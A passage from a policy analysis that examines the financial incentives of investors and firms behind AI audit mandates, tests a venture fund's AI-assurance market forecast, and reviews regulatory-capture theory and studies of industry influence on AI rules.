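The numbers in this example are illustrative. A law requires ten developers to be audited, and each pays $2 million a year for its audit, which creates a market of $20 million a year. One safety company wins a quarter of that market, or $5 million in new annual revenue. If buyers pay eight times annual revenue for such companies, the company's value rises by $40 million, and an investor with a 10% stake gains $4 million.

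The law might have passed without the investor's help. If the investor's advocacy raised the chance of passage by ten percentage points, it was worth a tenth of $4 million, or $400,000. If the investor is a venture fund, the managers' 20% carried interest on that amount is $80,000.

The next table shows how the fund's expected gain of $400,000 changes with the number of developers and the company's share of the market. The managers' part is a fifth of each figure.

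| Developers covered | 10% of the market | 25% of the market | 50% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 | $160,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 50 | $800,000 | $2 million | $4 million |

The managers' expected gain therefore ranges from $16,000 to $800,000. The lower end is a weak motive for people who run a $50 million fund, since the firm already collects about $1 million a year in fees. The upper end is a serious sum, but it depends on a law that covers 50 developers and a company that audits half of them.

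Three of the assumptions probably make the gain look too large. Some developers would buy audits without the law. If four of the ten did, the law would create only six new customers, and the managers' expected gain would fall from $80,000 to $48,000. A valuation of eight times revenue suits a software company, which can add customers at little cost, but an auditor has to hire more people as it takes on more clients. At twice revenue, the original $80,000 would fall to $20,000. Few witnesses can raise a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the increase were one point, the original $80,000 would fall to $8,000.

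The value of a narrow mandate also looks small relative to the size of the companies that might benefit. Alice's annual recurring revenue is almost five times the whole market in the example. The $40 million increase in value would be about 3% of Goodfire's valuation in February 2026. Investors who paid that much for Goodfire can't have been relying mainly on a law like the one in Illinois.

Investors might hope that a narrow law will lead to broader ones. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". An investor who expects broader laws could reasonably spend more on supporting the first mandate than it would earn from that mandate alone. But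 later laws may not widen the market. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size thresholds but not lower them, so regulation under that bill could only reduce the number of customers.

### What earlier mandates did for auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little business an audit mandate can produce. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias and post the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

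Auditors may have sold more than 18 audits to this group, because an employer could buy one and keep it private. Some of the 391 employers may not have used the tools at all. The law let employers decide whether their software fell within its scope, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the missing reports were violations.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that enforcement was also weak. The city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

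If frontier developers published audits at the rate Wright and colleagues found, the $20 million market in the worked example would shrink to less than $1 million. Illinois should get better compliance because it has only a few companies to watch, and they must file disclosure statements with the state from January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Developers must also send their audit reports to state officials, so a missing report will be easy to spot. The weak point is the computing threshold, because a developer knows how much computing its training used but outsiders usually have to estimate it.

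The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had the opposite result. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and its Section 404 required outside auditors to attest to listed companies' internal financial controls. In 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. The first year of compliance had cost them $4.36 million on average, including $1.3 million in additional audit fees. The association's members were paying these bills, so they had reason to stress the burden, but auditors undoubtedly earned much more.

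The two laws differed most in how easily a company could avoid buying an audit. Under one, regulators knew which companies were publicly listed, and a company that failed to file audited accounts risked losing its listing. A new oversight board inspected the auditors. New York's law relied on employers to recognise that it applied to them, and on job applicants to complain about missing audits, which they could not easily detect.

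Most of the new revenue from Sarbanes-Oxley went to large accounting firms that had audited these companies for years, and the same could happen in Illinois. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes State Representative Daniel Didech, who was comfortable keeping the mandate because both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The few start-ups able to do the audits in 2028 could charge a great deal if the column is right, but if Didech is right, they'll have to compete on price with firms that already have offices and staff worldwide.

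Revenue that depends on a law can also disappear when the law changes. Regulators relaxed the auditing standard for Section 404 in 2007 after complaints about its cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from the outside attestation. A buyer who pays eight times revenue for an AI auditor is betting that lawmakers won't weaken the AI audit requirement in similar ways.

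### Demand without a mandate

Alice and Gray Swan already sell AI testing that no law requires. Cooley notes that outside verification can find faults, reassure investors and the public, and may also lower the risk of a regulatory inquiry.

Many businesses won't buy an online service until the supplier produces a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's security controls. American law doesn't generally require the report, but suppliers pay for it because they would lose sales without it. Large customers could easily start to make the same demand of companies that sell AI agents.

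Insurers such as AIUC can also create demand for audits, because a company that wants their cover has to go through their tests. As other insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies, more companies may need specialist cover. An insurer has reason to refuse a weak audit because it bears the losses, whereas a developer that buys an audit only to comply with the law may prefer the cheapest auditor the state will accept.

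For this reason, a mandate may do less for the best auditors than for the cheapest. An auditor with excellent tests can charge more when its customers want to know what is wrong with their systems, but those tests are an unnecessary expense if customers only want a document to send to the state. Rules on competence can limit the problem. Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but a large accounting firm could satisfy that by hiring a few contractors.

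Voluntary demand also weakens the financial motive for advocacy. An investor whose companies already sell to banks and software firms gains only the additional sales a law brings. Investors have much more at stake when their company has no customers until the law takes effect, so their forecasts of what the law will achieve need closer scrutiny.

### Costs to the investor's other companies

The same rule can hurt other companies in a portfolio, though the price of the audit is rarely the main concern. For example, a fund that owns 0.01% of an AI developer worth $200 billion has a stake of $20 million. If buyers pay 25 times annual profit, an audit that costs the developer $2 million a year might reduce its value by $50 million, and the fund would lose $5,000. That is far less than the $4 million the fund could gain from a 10% stake in the auditor.

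Delays and restrictions cost far more. If a rule slowed the developer's releases and reduced its value by 1%, or $2 billion, the same fund would lose $200,000 and still come out well ahead. A larger investor with the same share of the auditor but 1% of the developer would lose $20 million, five times its gain from the auditor, and would want to stop the rule.

The ASSURE Act comes closer to this second case than the Illinois law. It would require developers to assess a new model's risks before using it internally, and would let a state office issue emergency orders. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects it to put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. As an Anthropic shareholder, Lionheart would bear part of any resulting loss.

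The cost of an audit law to a venture firm depends on which businesses the law covers. The $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois exempts almost every start-up, so a general venture firm could support that law at little cost to its portfolio. It would have more to lose from a law like New York's, which applies to any employer in the city that uses a hiring tool and could discourage customers from buying one. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance raised a related concern about California's AB 1405, warning that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A venture firm that had invested in 30 software start-ups and one auditor would have good financial reasons to agree.

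## Checking a market forecast used to argue for regulation

An investor can influence a debate about regulation by publishing a forecast that other people quote. In 2024 Juniper, the fund that invests only in AI assurance, projected that the world market for AI assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. That July, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used the forecast in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for Britain's new government published by the Social Market Foundation and the UK Day One Project. They recommended a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards on AI risk assessment, safety and security, and wrote that compliance requirements would "drive demand" for assurance technology. They also asked for £60 million of public money to develop the technology.

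A reader can check such a forecast by finding out who produced it, what it counts, what growth rate it implies, and whether it assumes the regulation it is used to support. The reader can then compare the forecast with what has happened since.

### From the fund to the briefing

The first page of the briefing attributes the $276 billion to "new modelling", and the third page to "recent estimates". Juniper's name appears only on page nine, in the frequently asked questions. The briefing says there that its definition of the technology comes from a Juniper report and credits the forecast to Juniper's modelling, but it doesn't mention that Juniper is an investor. Notes on page three lead to the report's website, so a careful reader could have found the source, but a minister who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that the number came from a venture fund.

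IAPS's summary of Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's *Assuring Growth* also credits "new modeling" and does not mention Juniper. The Social Market Foundation's media release described the market as "expected to be worth" $276 billion, but page three of the briefing says only that it "could" reach that size.

Two research papers then repeated the number. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gave it as the projected value of "AI de-risking" and credited Juniper in its reference list. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) attributed it to "one independent market study", though it warned that projections vary widely with definitions. The nonprofit arm of Eticas, which sells AI audits, published the second paper. The figure in all five publications comes from one forecast, but a lawmaker who came across them all might think that several groups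 had reached the same estimate.

### Who produced the forecast, and what it counts

Juniper published the forecast in the year it launched its first fund, and DNV describes its second fund as still open to new partners. The firm's interest in a large market is a reason to check the forecast, but a specialist fund may know the companies better than a general analyst does.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list five kinds of assurance technology: tools for aligning AI with its developers' goals, security for AI systems, auditing tools, risk management tools, and ways to identify AI-generated content and AI agents. Their examples include tamper-proof enclosures for chips, content moderation services and AI that defends companies against hackers. A safety standard for powerful models would create little demand for some of these. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also say the category includes technologies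 that don't exist yet, so any sales figure for 2030 is partly a guess about what will be invented by then.

Audits of frontier models could supply only a tiny part of the $276 billion total. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a short audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the most demanding kind several million dollars a year. If 100 developers, far more than the Illinois law is likely to cover, each paid $5 million a year, they would spend $500 million, less than 0.2% of the total.

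### The growth rate

To grow from $1.6 billion to $276 billion in seven years, the market would have to become about 172 times as large. The yearly growth rate is the seventh root of 172, minus one, or about 109%, so sales would have to more than double every year. Growth in 2030 alone would account for more than half of the final total.

Small changes in the annual growth rate greatly change the forecast. At 80% a year, which is still very fast, the same starting market would reach $98 billion in 2030. At 40%, it would reach $17 billion.

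Juniper's forecast would make AI assurance as large in 2030 as the established information security industry in 2027. Software Strategies Blog's *AI Market Forecasts* puts all enterprise spending on information security that year at $276.1 billion.

### Whether the forecast assumes new rules

A search for Juniper's method turned up only publications that repeat the result, so the forecast's assumptions remain unknown, including whether the $276 billion depends on new laws. The briefing cites Juniper's report when it calls the EU AI Act an existing source of demand, so Juniper probably took regulation into account, but the citation doesn't show how much of the forecast depends on it.

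A market forecast could make the argument for regulation circular if it already assumes the regulation will pass. Suppose a market would reach $20 billion with mandatory standards and $12 billion without them. The standards would add $8 billion in sales, so anyone who cites the full $20 billion as a reason to pass them is counting $12 billion that would have come anyway. The $20 billion figure also can't prove that a market of that size is coming, because it assumes lawmakers will pass the standards. A forecaster can avoid both problems by publishing both figures.

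Those sales are also a cost to the buyers. A larger assurance market benefits the public only if the products prevent harm or let people use AI that they would otherwise avoid. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that standards would speed up adoption, but the size of the market is not evidence for that.

Some other forecasters state what regulation they expect. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) projects spending of more than $1 billion in 2030 and predicts that AI regulation will extend to 75% of the world's economies by then. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* names regulation as one of three main drivers. Using either forecast to argue for regulation would carry the same risk of circularity, but readers could see that risk.

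### What has happened since 2024

If the market Juniper forecast grew at a steady 109% a year, it would be worth about $14.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. The most comparable recent figures are much lower. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated spending on products that secure AI at $2.8 billion in 2026, rising to $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028.

Juniper's definition appears to be wider than Gartner's, which centres on security and governance software, so their figures should differ somewhat. But to account for the whole gap, products outside Gartner's definition would have to bring in almost $12 billion in 2026. That is more than 100 times the annual recurring revenue of Alice, one of the larger companies in the field.

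The field is still growing quickly, by 83% in 2026 on Gartner's figures, and Juniper's forecast runs for another four years. Sales could also jump if spending on AI itself keeps rising. In July, Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on AI models and platforms at $64 billion for the year, up 63%. If that pace continued, the total would reach about $456 billion in 2030, and meeting Juniper's forecast would require customers to spend roughly 60 cents on assurance for every dollar they spent on models and platforms. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* describes a forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro that implies about two cents for each dollar of enterprise AI spending. The two ratios measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

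Britain has not followed the briefing's main recommendation so far. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out a voluntary code of ethics, work towards professional certification, and an £11 million innovation fund. If Juniper's model assumed that governments would make standards compulsory, part of the shortfall is due to government decisions and is weak evidence about the quality of the modelling.

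### The estimate for Britain

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculated that British companies could earn "almost $24 billion (£18 billion)" a year by 2030 if they won the same share of the AI assurance market as they had of the global cybersecurity market in 2022, around 8.5%. This share of $276 billion is $23.5 billion, so the arithmetic is sound apart from some generous rounding. They cautioned that the return was difficult to predict, but the only alternative they discussed was Britain winning a larger share.

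The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports that the country's entire AI sector had revenue of £23.9 billion that year. The briefing's estimate for assurance alone is three quarters of that.

A better documented estimate appeared four months after the briefing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the British market, under a contract that Contracts Finder (2023) lists at £159,725. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that 524 firms supplied AI assurance and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in it, and the others included 225 AI developers and 182 firms with several lines of business. DSIT published the consultancy's full assessment as an annex, so readers can examine the method.

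The £1.01 billion is gross value added, roughly the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy from others. Gross value added is smaller than revenue, but *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports the same £1 billion as revenue. In the British AI sector as a whole, value added was about half of revenue in 2024.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion of value added by 2035 if growth continues at the rate of the previous five years, even with many current barriers still in place. The government promoted this figure under the headline *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, which makes growth that the consultants expected anyway sound like a result of policy. The 2025 roadmap raised the 2035 figure to £18.8 billion, on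 the condition that Britain removes barriers to AI adoption. The briefing's £18 billion is an estimate of revenue in 2030, so the roadmap's similar figure for value added in 2035 doesn't confirm it.

### Why the forecasts differ

Two more market research firms have made forecasts for similar markets. Dell'Oro expects AI systems security to grow from almost nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030. MarketsandMarkets expects growth from $3.09 billion in 2026 to $11.61 billion by 2031, as reported in SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*. The growth rates in the table are calculated from the published start and end figures, except for Forrester, whose starting figure is calculated from its published growth rate.

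| Forecast | What it counts | Unit | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | AI assurance technology, worldwide | Market size | $1.6 billion (2023) | $276 billion (2030) | 109% |
| Frontier Economics | AI assurance firms in Britain | Value added | £1.01 billion (2024) | £6.53 billion (2035) | 18.5% |
| UK government, 2025 | AI assurance firms in Britain | Value added | £1.01 billion (2024) | £18.8 billion (2035) | 30% |
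| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software, worldwide | Spending | About $3.3 billion (2024) | $15.8 billion (2030) | 30% |
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance platforms | Spending | $492 million (2026) | Over $1 billion (2030) | At least 19% |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Products for securing AI | Spending | $2.8 billion (2026) | $4.8 billion (2027) | 69% |
| SecurityWorldMarket | AI trust, risk and security management | Market size | $3.09 billion (2026) | $11.61 billion (2031) | 30% |

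Comparing two forecasts' estimates of a market's size today helps explain why their predictions differ. If those estimates differ, the forecasters are probably counting different things. If the forecasts start from the same estimate but differ about 2030, the forecasters made different assumptions about what will happen in between.

Forrester's and Gartner's forecasts differ mostly because the firms define the market differently. Forrester's growth rate implies about $5.5 billion of governance software in 2026, eleven times Gartner's February figure. By 2030 Forrester's figure is about sixteen times Gartner's, so faster growth adds fairly little to the gap. Gartner's own forecasts also vary with the definition. Its August release puts AI governance platforms at $275 million for 2026, a little over half of the February figure. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $51 billion of spending that year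 on "AI cybersecurity", a category that presumably includes the use of AI to protect ordinary computer systems. Quoting that figure could produce an error of a factor of 18.

The two British government forecasts have the same starting point, so the extra £12 billion in the later one comes entirely from assumptions about AI adoption. Juniper's forecast is also large because of the growth it assumes. At Frontier Economics' growth rate, Juniper's 2023 market of $1.6 billion would reach only $5.2 billion by 2030. If Britain had 8.5% of that 2023 market, its share would have been $136 million, about a tenth of what Frontier found there a year later. Juniper therefore seems to have started from a narrower count, or a much smaller British share, and still reached a far higher total.

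The other forecasters have their own interests. DSIT wants the British industry to grow. Gartner and Forrester sell research to technology companies, and Gartner's August release advertises a service that helps vendors benchmark their market share. Vendors have more reason to buy research about a market that seems to be booming, but clients who use these forecasts to set budgets also need them to be roughly right.

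### What a weak forecast does to the argument

Juniper's forecast looks far too high on the evidence available in 2026. This weakens the claim that assurance could earn Britain £18 billion a year, but it may not change what the government should spend. The £60 million the briefing requested is about 6% of what British assurance firms already add to the economy each year, so the programme could be worthwhile even in a much smaller market. Its supporters would need to argue for it using a lower forecast.

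The safety argument doesn't depend on the forecast. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say mandatory standards are necessary for safety and security, and would limit them to significant risks such as the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. If a faulty AI system could shut down a power grid, the case for testing it first is the same whether assurance companies eventually earn $5 billion or $276 billion. Lawmakers would have to judge that case on evidence about how likely such failures are, how well the tests detect them, and what the tests cost.

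## Telling expert evidence from commercial advocacy

Many of the people who know most about testing AI earn their living from it. People who spend years attacking models at companies such as Gray Swan or Apollo Research learn which safeguards fail and how, and few outsiders get the same chance. Lawmakers who refused to hear anyone with a financial interest would lose most of that knowledge, but believing everything these experts say would risk basing laws on claims that serve to sell a product. Experiments on auditors suggest that a financial interest can bias people without their knowing it.

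Testimony often combines useful evidence with self-interest. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The staffer said they gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the company. It would have been a mistake to accept or reject the testimony as a whole.

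### Three theories of who shapes a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation generally "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, as *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes him. An industry can use the state to keep out competitors, hold up prices or help products that sell alongside its own. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. An audit mandate does even more for auditors, because it requires companies to buy audits.

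Stigler's theory predicts that rules will favour small groups with a lot at stake, since they have more reason to organise than millions of people who each lose a little. Dickinson expects this to help companies like Google and Facebook, which would shape the rules meant to constrain them. The prediction is less clear for an audit law like Illinois's, because a few auditors get the new business while a few very rich developers bear the costs and can easily afford to fight the law.

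The economist Bruce Yandle set out the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The theory predicts that a lasting rule will often have both kinds of supporter, and that the commercial supporters will gain from details the moral ones don't watch. In 1977, for example, Congress changed the Clean Air Act, effectively making new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner coal from the west.

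In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, Baptists support a rule on moral grounds and bootleggers support it because they profit from it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory fits this field awkwardly because one person can be both. A fund manager who has feared AI for a decade and now owns a tenth of an auditing firm has moral and financial reasons to support regulation.

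In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a third possibility, information capture. A well-resourced group sends an agency so much technical material that officials and rival groups can't keep up, and the agency comes to depend on the group's account of the facts. This can happen without anyone lying or offering officials jobs. If this theory holds for AI, we would expect businesses to send regulators more technical evidence than other groups do.

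### What it takes to prove capture

A rule that benefits a group may also benefit the public, so the benefit alone doesn't show capture, though all three theories make it tempting to infer it. Under the standard that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), an analyst has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the group's interest, and show that the group was responsible for the move.

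California's SB 813 shows how much evidence a charge of capture requires. If the public interest required that people harmed by AI could sue, the legal defence in the 2025 version worked against that interest and suited Fathom's hopes of becoming a certifier. An analyst could have used this as a reasonable start on a case for capture. But the legislature dropped the defence before it passed the bill, so a charge of capture against the final law would need to show some other shift away from the public interest.

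People also disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but only a few people mentioned innovation, fairness or privacy. An analyst who cares most about innovation might think a strict audit law mainly benefits auditors, while one who cares most about preventing harm might consider it a success.

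Wei and colleagues adapt Carpenter's standard for their own definition, which counts corporate influence as capture only if it leads to bad policy. Most of their interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured as of early 2024, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

Other researchers use the word "capture" more freely. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. This count helps with the part of Carpenter's standard that concerns what companies did, but it can't establish that any particular rule ended up worse for the public.

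### Testing an argument before there is a rule

Lawmakers have to judge most arguments before a rule exists, so proof of regulatory capture would come too late for them, but they can still test the arguments themselves.

The most useful test is whether other people can check the evidence. A result that anyone can reproduce doesn't depend on the motives of whoever found it. Frontier Economics' estimate of Britain's assurance market passes this test, while Juniper's forecast fails it. But the test can be unfair to people who find dangerous flaws. A red-teamer who published the prompts that made a model explain how to build a weapon would help criminals. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute often keeps its evaluation results private, partly for security reasons. An official or a second tester could check such evidence in confidence. Published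 evidence can also mislead, for example if an auditor releases ten audits that found serious faults and withholds ninety that found none.

Lawmakers can also ask whether experts without a stake in a proposal agree with it. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a market in which private regulators would compete to oversee AI companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) examined the incentives in such a market and warned that some would fail to attract good regulators and others would do active harm.

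However, experts without a stake are hard to find. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a small group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with the AI developer DeepMind, and a large share had. Agreement among academics can therefore reflect shared funding or careers, while disagreement may only mean that an outsider doesn't know how the testing works.

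Dates can rule out some motives. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, now advises Fathom, but the proposal appeared more than four years before Fathom's launch, so that role can't explain it. An early date may still leave other interests in place. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and private regulators would have overseen companies like OpenAI. Dates also can't show whether someone pushed harder for a long-held view after investing in it.

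A company's support for a provision is better evidence of sincerity if the provision would cost the company money than if it would make the company money. For example, a company that sells both monitoring and audits would lose some business under AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work. But if it lost $300,000 in monitoring contracts and gained $5 million in audits, its support would be very little evidence of sincerity.

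An expensive provision may also cost rivals more than it costs the advocate. The former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies sometimes want their existing practices written into law because their competitors would have to pay to catch up. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

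A proposal deserves a closer look if it requires the advocate's own method and excludes others that would work equally well. The scrubber rule did this by favouring one way of reducing sulphur over a switch to cleaner coal. A company that sells interpretability tools might similarly ask lawmakers to require inspections of a model's internal processes, even though lawmakers need evidence that the model's safeguards work, which red-teaming might supply for less money. The company may still be right. People tend to build the product they think works best, and that belief could explain both the product and the proposal. A neutrally worded proposal can also favour its advocate if the conditions for becoming an auditor exclude most competitors, as those in the 2025 version of SB 813 might have done.

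Careful advocates state what they don't know and what else might work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warned about Juniper's forecast, for example, even though the warning made the forecast less useful to Eticas for selling audits. But advocates can also use doubt to delay a law, because they can always find another open question. Tobacco companies spent decades stressing the gaps in the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Advocates who are sincere about their uncertainty should be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

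The tests aren't equally important, so adding up passes and failures would be a mistake. An investor who bought shares last month and supports only profitable provisions may still be right, and if the evidence is open, lawmakers can check. When the evidence is secret, lawmakers can do little but trust the advocate, even one with a spotless record.

### What commenters send to regulators

Before an American agency finishes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to find out who gives regulators evidence about AI. They collected 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information, from 10 federal agencies. They chose only dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

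The 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. Their main statistical table lists only 26 dockets for these comments, so some dockets may have contributed none.

The researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. They then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the citations from every comment, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. When they checked its output against the hand-marked comments, about 80% of the links and footnotes it had extracted were correct, and it had found slightly more than 80% of those it should have found. They then sorted 26,540 citations by type, using simple rules, a second AI model and some manual work. Websites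 made up 54%, research articles 20%, government resources 19% and legal sources 6%.

The table compares each group with businesses for comments of equal length. A figure of 2 means the group cited twice as many sources as businesses did. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Commenters | All sources | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
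| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Businesses relied mostly on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited far more legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal argument.

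Citing one's own work was common in every group. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% did it at least once, but 38 organisations made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who checked only businesses for self-citation would miss 28 of them.

A separate analysis of research articles found that 40.3% of those cited by universities were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. The paper's discussion says that businesses most often refer to their own research, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. However, 64.1% of the businesses' citations to their own articles were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are common in AI research and made up 41.9% of all the articles cited, so citing one is not evidence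 of bad faith, but an official may be the first outsider to judge the work.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. Businesses didn't supply more technical evidence than other groups, and they cited less formal literature. But companies can also influence officials through lobbying, the press and testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

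The study also measures something narrower than Wagner's theory describes. Because it compares comments of equal length, it can't show whether businesses sent longer comments. It leaves out every attachment after the first, and a company might put material meant to overwhelm an agency in those later attachments, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. It also has no separate results for AI safety companies, so it can't show whether auditors and their investors behave like other businesses.

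Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen officials' choices. That description seems generous, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources of every kind in favour of a single policy, and the study didn't record which policies the commenters supported.

Tran and colleagues cite an earlier study, Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), which found a clearer link between evidence and interests in comments on tobacco rules at the Food and Drug Administration. Opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest. The two results are compatible, because the tobacco study compared opponents with supporters, while Tran and colleagues compared types of organisation. A study that recorded each commenter's position on AI rules might well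 find the same pattern as the tobacco study.

An agency may cite an investor's evidence without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues summarise research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect their rules in court.

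### How AI companies influence policy

Much of this influence leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, philanthropic grant-makers and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy, then asked what was missing and which ways mattered most.

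Agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Examples include presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China and offering a company's own safety policy as the natural starting point for a law. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics through funding and access to computing power came up in ten. Information management, which includes withholding facts about how a model works and publicising only favourable examples, came up in nine. The social or technical status of company executives and influence over the media each came up in seven.

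Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the tactic closest to Wagner's theory. This fits what Tran and colleagues found in public comments. On this evidence, lawmakers should worry more about what companies leave out than about companies sending too much information.

These figures count the interviews in which a subject came up, so they don't measure how much influence each method had. Showing interviewees a list may have prompted some of their answers, and company staff might have given a different account. The interviews took place before Illinois or California passed audit laws.

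Investors in AI safety companies can use some of the same methods. Juniper's forecast, for example, was a form of agenda-setting. One interviewee thought AI auditors could come to share the industry's outlook because they attend the same policy and standards events as AI developers.

### Safety as a reason for rules and against them

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, summarises the reasons as technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large companies. These companies could support demanding rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Metcalf also reviews several proposed remedies and finds them inadequate.

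The best reply is that large AI companies don't seem to want strict rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. An economist among them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter to competition when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another expert thought that developers had no reason to seek such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful, but now they are.

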